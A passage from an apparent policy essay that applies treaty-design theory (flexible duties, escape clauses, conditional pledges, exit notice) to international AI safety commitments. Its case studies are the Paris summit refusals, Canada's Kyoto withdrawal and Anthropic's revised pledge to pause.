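| Each of the three other keen states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
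| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Adding the reluctant state lowers the total, and the three keen states that did not propose the treaty cut their pollution further than they would without it. They are willing to do so because the reluctant state's cut is worth a lot to them.

In Gilligan's example, the reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, polluting freely while the others cut back. It joins only because he assumes unanimity, so that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty and the bargaining goes on. He acknowledges this limitation. In AI, nobody can currently threaten to abandon an agreement if one state refuses, since France launched the Paris Call without the United States and would presumably do so again. Setting separate levels for each state therefore removes a reason to exclude a reluctant state without giving it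 a reason to join.

Some commitments also work only if all members adopt the same terms. Gilligan's example is a common currency, which needs one money supply. In AI, a standard format for incident reports is useful only if members share it, but testing periods can differ, with one country requiring eight weeks and another two.

Later research supports flexible terms, with qualifications. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, so a simple choice between depth and participation is misleading. An AI commitment could, for instance, be strict about reports and lenient about delays. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off does exist in a group's first trade agreement, because members of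 large groups want different things, but they expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements.

Separate terms also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single agreement offers every state the same incentives regardless of its costs, while tailored agreements require more negotiation. Ten states negotiating in pairs would need 45 agreements. A coalition could get most of the benefit of separate terms with three or four classes of members, perhaps those in the table of domestic costs.

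### The objection from fairness

A's supporters may not tolerate ten weeks of testing if C does only two, although the three-country example assumes they will. A's government would have to explain why C's developers do less testing when they may be competing with A's for the same customers.

Suppose no country's supporters will let it do more than twice as much as any other member. If C is in the coalition and does 2, A and B can each do at most 4, for a total of 10. Without C, B does 6 and A does 10, for a total of 16. The old argument for dropping the reluctant member then applies again, but only if A's supporters compare it only with other members. If they also look at what C does outside the coalition, dropping C doesn't help.

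Setting a separate level for each member also encourages members to bargain their own levels down. If A claims that its supporters will tolerate only 5 and B claims only 3, the total falls from 18 to 10. Each has a reason to do this, because a member gets better terms when its supporters will accept only a narrow range of agreements (a small win-set), or when it pretends that they will.

Both problems are smaller when a member's level depends on facts that others can check. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. An AI coalition could similarly set duties by a country's computing power, or by whether a company there trains models above a certain size. The strictest duties would then fall on the United States and China, where they would do the most good but where governments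 are least willing to accept them.

The Paris Call gives developers and governments different duties, but it gives all governments the same duties, whether or not they host a frontier developer. After the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Takaichi of Japan said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reports. A text with separate levels of duties for governments would fit that view better.

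### Tools for keeping members

Separate levels help with differences that exist when members sign. Other tools deal with changes that come later.

| Tool | Departure it prevents | Departure it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Different duties | A member leaves because the common rule is too strict for its supporters | A member claims to tolerate less than it does |
| Later deadlines | A member leaves because it lacks staff or time | A member does nothing until the deadline, then leaves |
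| Escape clause | A member leaves for good over a temporary problem | A member suspends its duty, often if this is cheap |
| Duties conditional on others' conduct | A member leaves because its rivals don't comply | Everybody stops when one member does |
| Regular peer review | A member quietly neglects its duty | A member refuses openly |
| Exit with notice | A member leaves overnight | Any member leaves after waiting |

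**Later deadlines** help when a member has to build something, such as a testing institute. They do little for a duty to hold back models, because the delay will cost a developer as much in three years as it does today. The ozone agreement gave some members ten extra years, which would be far too long for AI.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines an escape clause as a provision that lets a country suspend a concession without violating or ending the agreement. Nearly all trade agreements have one. Governments can't foresee how much pressure their industries will put on them, and without a temporary way out they might have to abandon the agreement, or never dare to sign it.

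Rosendorff and Milner argue mainly that a state must give something up to use the escape clause. Suppose membership is worth 20 to a state. It loses 4 by complying in a normal year and 30 in a crisis, when a foreign rival is about to overtake its AI developers.

| Price of using the escape clause | Normal year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10 | Complies | Escapes, then returns |
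| 25 | Complies | Leaves |

If the price of not complying is 1, the state never complies. If it is 25, the state would rather give up its membership, which is worth 20, than pay to keep it. At any price between 4 and 20, a state with an ordinary problem finds it cheaper to comply, while a state in a crisis pays and remains a member, so nobody has to judge whether the crisis is real.

Under the trade rules, a government that protects an industry in this way must compensate its partners by lowering another barrier, or accept equivalent barriers in return. Similarly, an AI developer that skipped a test could accept a stricter duty elsewhere, such as admitting outside evaluators for the next six months and publishing everything they find. No court would have to enforce this, because the developer would want others to believe its next commitment.

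Many AI commitments contain an escape clause that signatories can use without giving anything in return. Under the Paris Call, for example, a developer can decline an independent evaluation it finds inappropriate and owes nothing for doing so. Easy escape clauses also get used in place of more demanding ones. In trade, companies file complaints of unfair pricing partly because this lets their government restrict imports without paying compensation.

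An escape clause is poorly suited to acts that can't be undone. A government that uses one to impose a tariff can lift the tariff the next year, but a developer that has published a dangerous model's weights can't get them back.

Conditional duties reassure a member that it won't be the only one to hold back. Their weakness is that one failure can spread. Suppose each of ten members has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the duty lapses as soon as anyone fails, it has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the year. If it continues as long as at least eight members comply, the chance is 93 per cent. A coalition should therefore tolerate a few failures, unless the member that fails is the one all the others fear. Members also have to see each other's conduct, or suspicion will do as much damage as a breach.

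**Peer review**, in which members regularly examine each other's record, makes it embarrassing to neglect commitments. It works less well if members need something from the government or company under review, which may be why Britain avoided judging whether Google had kept its Seoul promises. Reviewers also need to agree on what members promised. The version of the Paris Call published by the Government of the Netherlands lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the word "verification" does not appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

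**Requiring notice before exit** gives the remaining members time to negotiate or prepare. The voluntary AI texts have no notice clause because governments can ignore the texts. A promise to announce a departure six months ahead would be just as unenforceable, but it would be easy to make, and a government that wants to leave would have to defend the decision in public.

### The refusals in Paris

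The United States and the United Kingdom signed the declarations at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but both had new governments by February 2025, when they refused to sign the Paris summit statement.

Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly benefit incumbents. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, he also objected to reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening screws" on American technology companies.

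The British government cited the national interest and said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. Britain thus said the text did not go far enough, whereas the United States rejected its direction. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, but it did not give that as a reason.

Most of the tools would have made no difference. The statement set no measurable requirements, so the two governments had nothing to postpone or be excused from. A conditional pledge would not have kept them either, because neither had complained that others would fail to comply.

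Britain might have signed if France had split the text into separate chapters, including an optional one on national security, because that would have addressed Britain's stated objection. The United States has since seemed willing to accept some parts of a larger agenda too. It stayed in the network of testing institutes, and in November 2026 it joined Britain in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. These commitments directly serve American industry or security. A lead actor that offered separate chapters could probably get the United States to sign one on measurement, but not one on delaying models.

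The United States signed again in New Delhi a year later because the text was loose, but that text did not revive the work on risk thresholds that the United States had promised in Seoul.

### Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol

Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol is a harder test, because the protocol was a treaty with specific obligations. Canada promised that its average greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 would be 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the government gave a year's notice of withdrawal, and Canada left two weeks before the five-year period ended.

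Kyoto already set separate emissions levels for different countries, and Gilligan cites it as an example. Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent. Within the European Union's joint target, Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 per cent, while Portugal could increase its own by 27 per cent. The separate levels didn't keep Canada in the treaty, because negotiators set them in 1997, before Canada's oil production grew and a Conservative government that had never liked the treaty took office in 2006.

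Domestic law didn't keep Canada committed either. A commitment in domestic law is stronger than a signature, but it can be repealed once it loses majority support. In 2007 the opposition parties, which together had a majority in parliament, passed an act that required the government to plan for compliance. The Conservatives won their own majority in 2011 and repealed the act the next year.

The Kyoto Protocol let countries that exceeded their limits buy emission credits from others, which worked somewhat like an escape clause that countries paid to use. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at about $14 billion. To leave, Canada only had to send a letter and accept some damage to its reputation. This is the case in Rosendorff and Milner's argument where a country loses more by using the escape clause than by leaving. The penalty for missing a target was a stricter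 limit in the next period, which did not deter Canada because it did not intend to take part in that period.

Kent also complained that the protocol didn't cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. If Canada had made its promise to cut emissions conditional on American participation, the promise would never have taken effect, because the United States never ratified the treaty. Canada could have stayed a member without cutting anything.

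Under the Copenhagen Accord, a voluntary arrangement of 2009, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, and explicitly tied this target to the American one. Canada didn't withdraw the promise, but it missed the target.

The European Union made a better conditional pledge in the same years. It promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, but it beat the lower one. A pledge with an unconditional minimum still commits a member to some action if the condition isn't met.

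### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

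In the October 2024 version of the old policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. These conditions made the escape clause burdensome to use, much as Rosendorff and Milner recommend.

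| Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards, and | Version of October 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has already passed the threshold unprotected | May lower its safeguards, at a price | Need not pause |
| Anthropic is first, with a narrow lead | Must pause | Need not pause |
| Anthropic is first, with a large lead | Must pause | May still pause |

The important change is in the middle row. Under the old policy, a company that reached a danger first had to stop while its rivals caught up. Stopping hurts a company most in that situation, which is also the most likely one when several developers are close together.

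Anthropic could have promised to pause on the condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised to do the same. It would have had less reason to withdraw this pledge, since it would never have had to pause alone. But no rival had matched Anthropic's actual promise to pause, so the conditional pledge would never have taken effect.

A pledge to pause if rivals also pause would still have been more useful to a lead actor, such as a government, than one that depends on Anthropic's lead. If three companies each promise to pause when the other two do, a government can collect the promises and announce that the conditions are met. Rivals can't activate a pledge that depends on Anthropic's lead by offering to pause. Even if they all made that offer and adopted perfect safeguards, Anthropic could continue because they were close behind.

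Flexibility kept Anthropic in the coalition. It is still a signatory of the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it later signed the White House accord and the Paris Call. The regular risk reports and published plans for safety work that replaced its pledge give outsiders more to check, but the pledge was the only part that could have cost the company months of sales.

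Whether the revision made the commitment meaningless depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old wording. If it would have broken the pledge the first time a pause became expensive, the revision made its policy more accurate, and the public lost only a false assurance. If it would have paused, the revision removed a real safeguard. The risk reports could eventually provide some evidence if they show that the company trained or released a model without the safeguards its earlier policy required.

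Amodei's later proposals suggest that he still sees a use for joint restraint. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could tell each company whether the other had really paused, which no developer could have known in 2023. A government that wants to restore the pledge could ask each company to renew it on the condition that the other verifiably pauses, and to maintain a minimum standard of safeguards even if a rival refuses.
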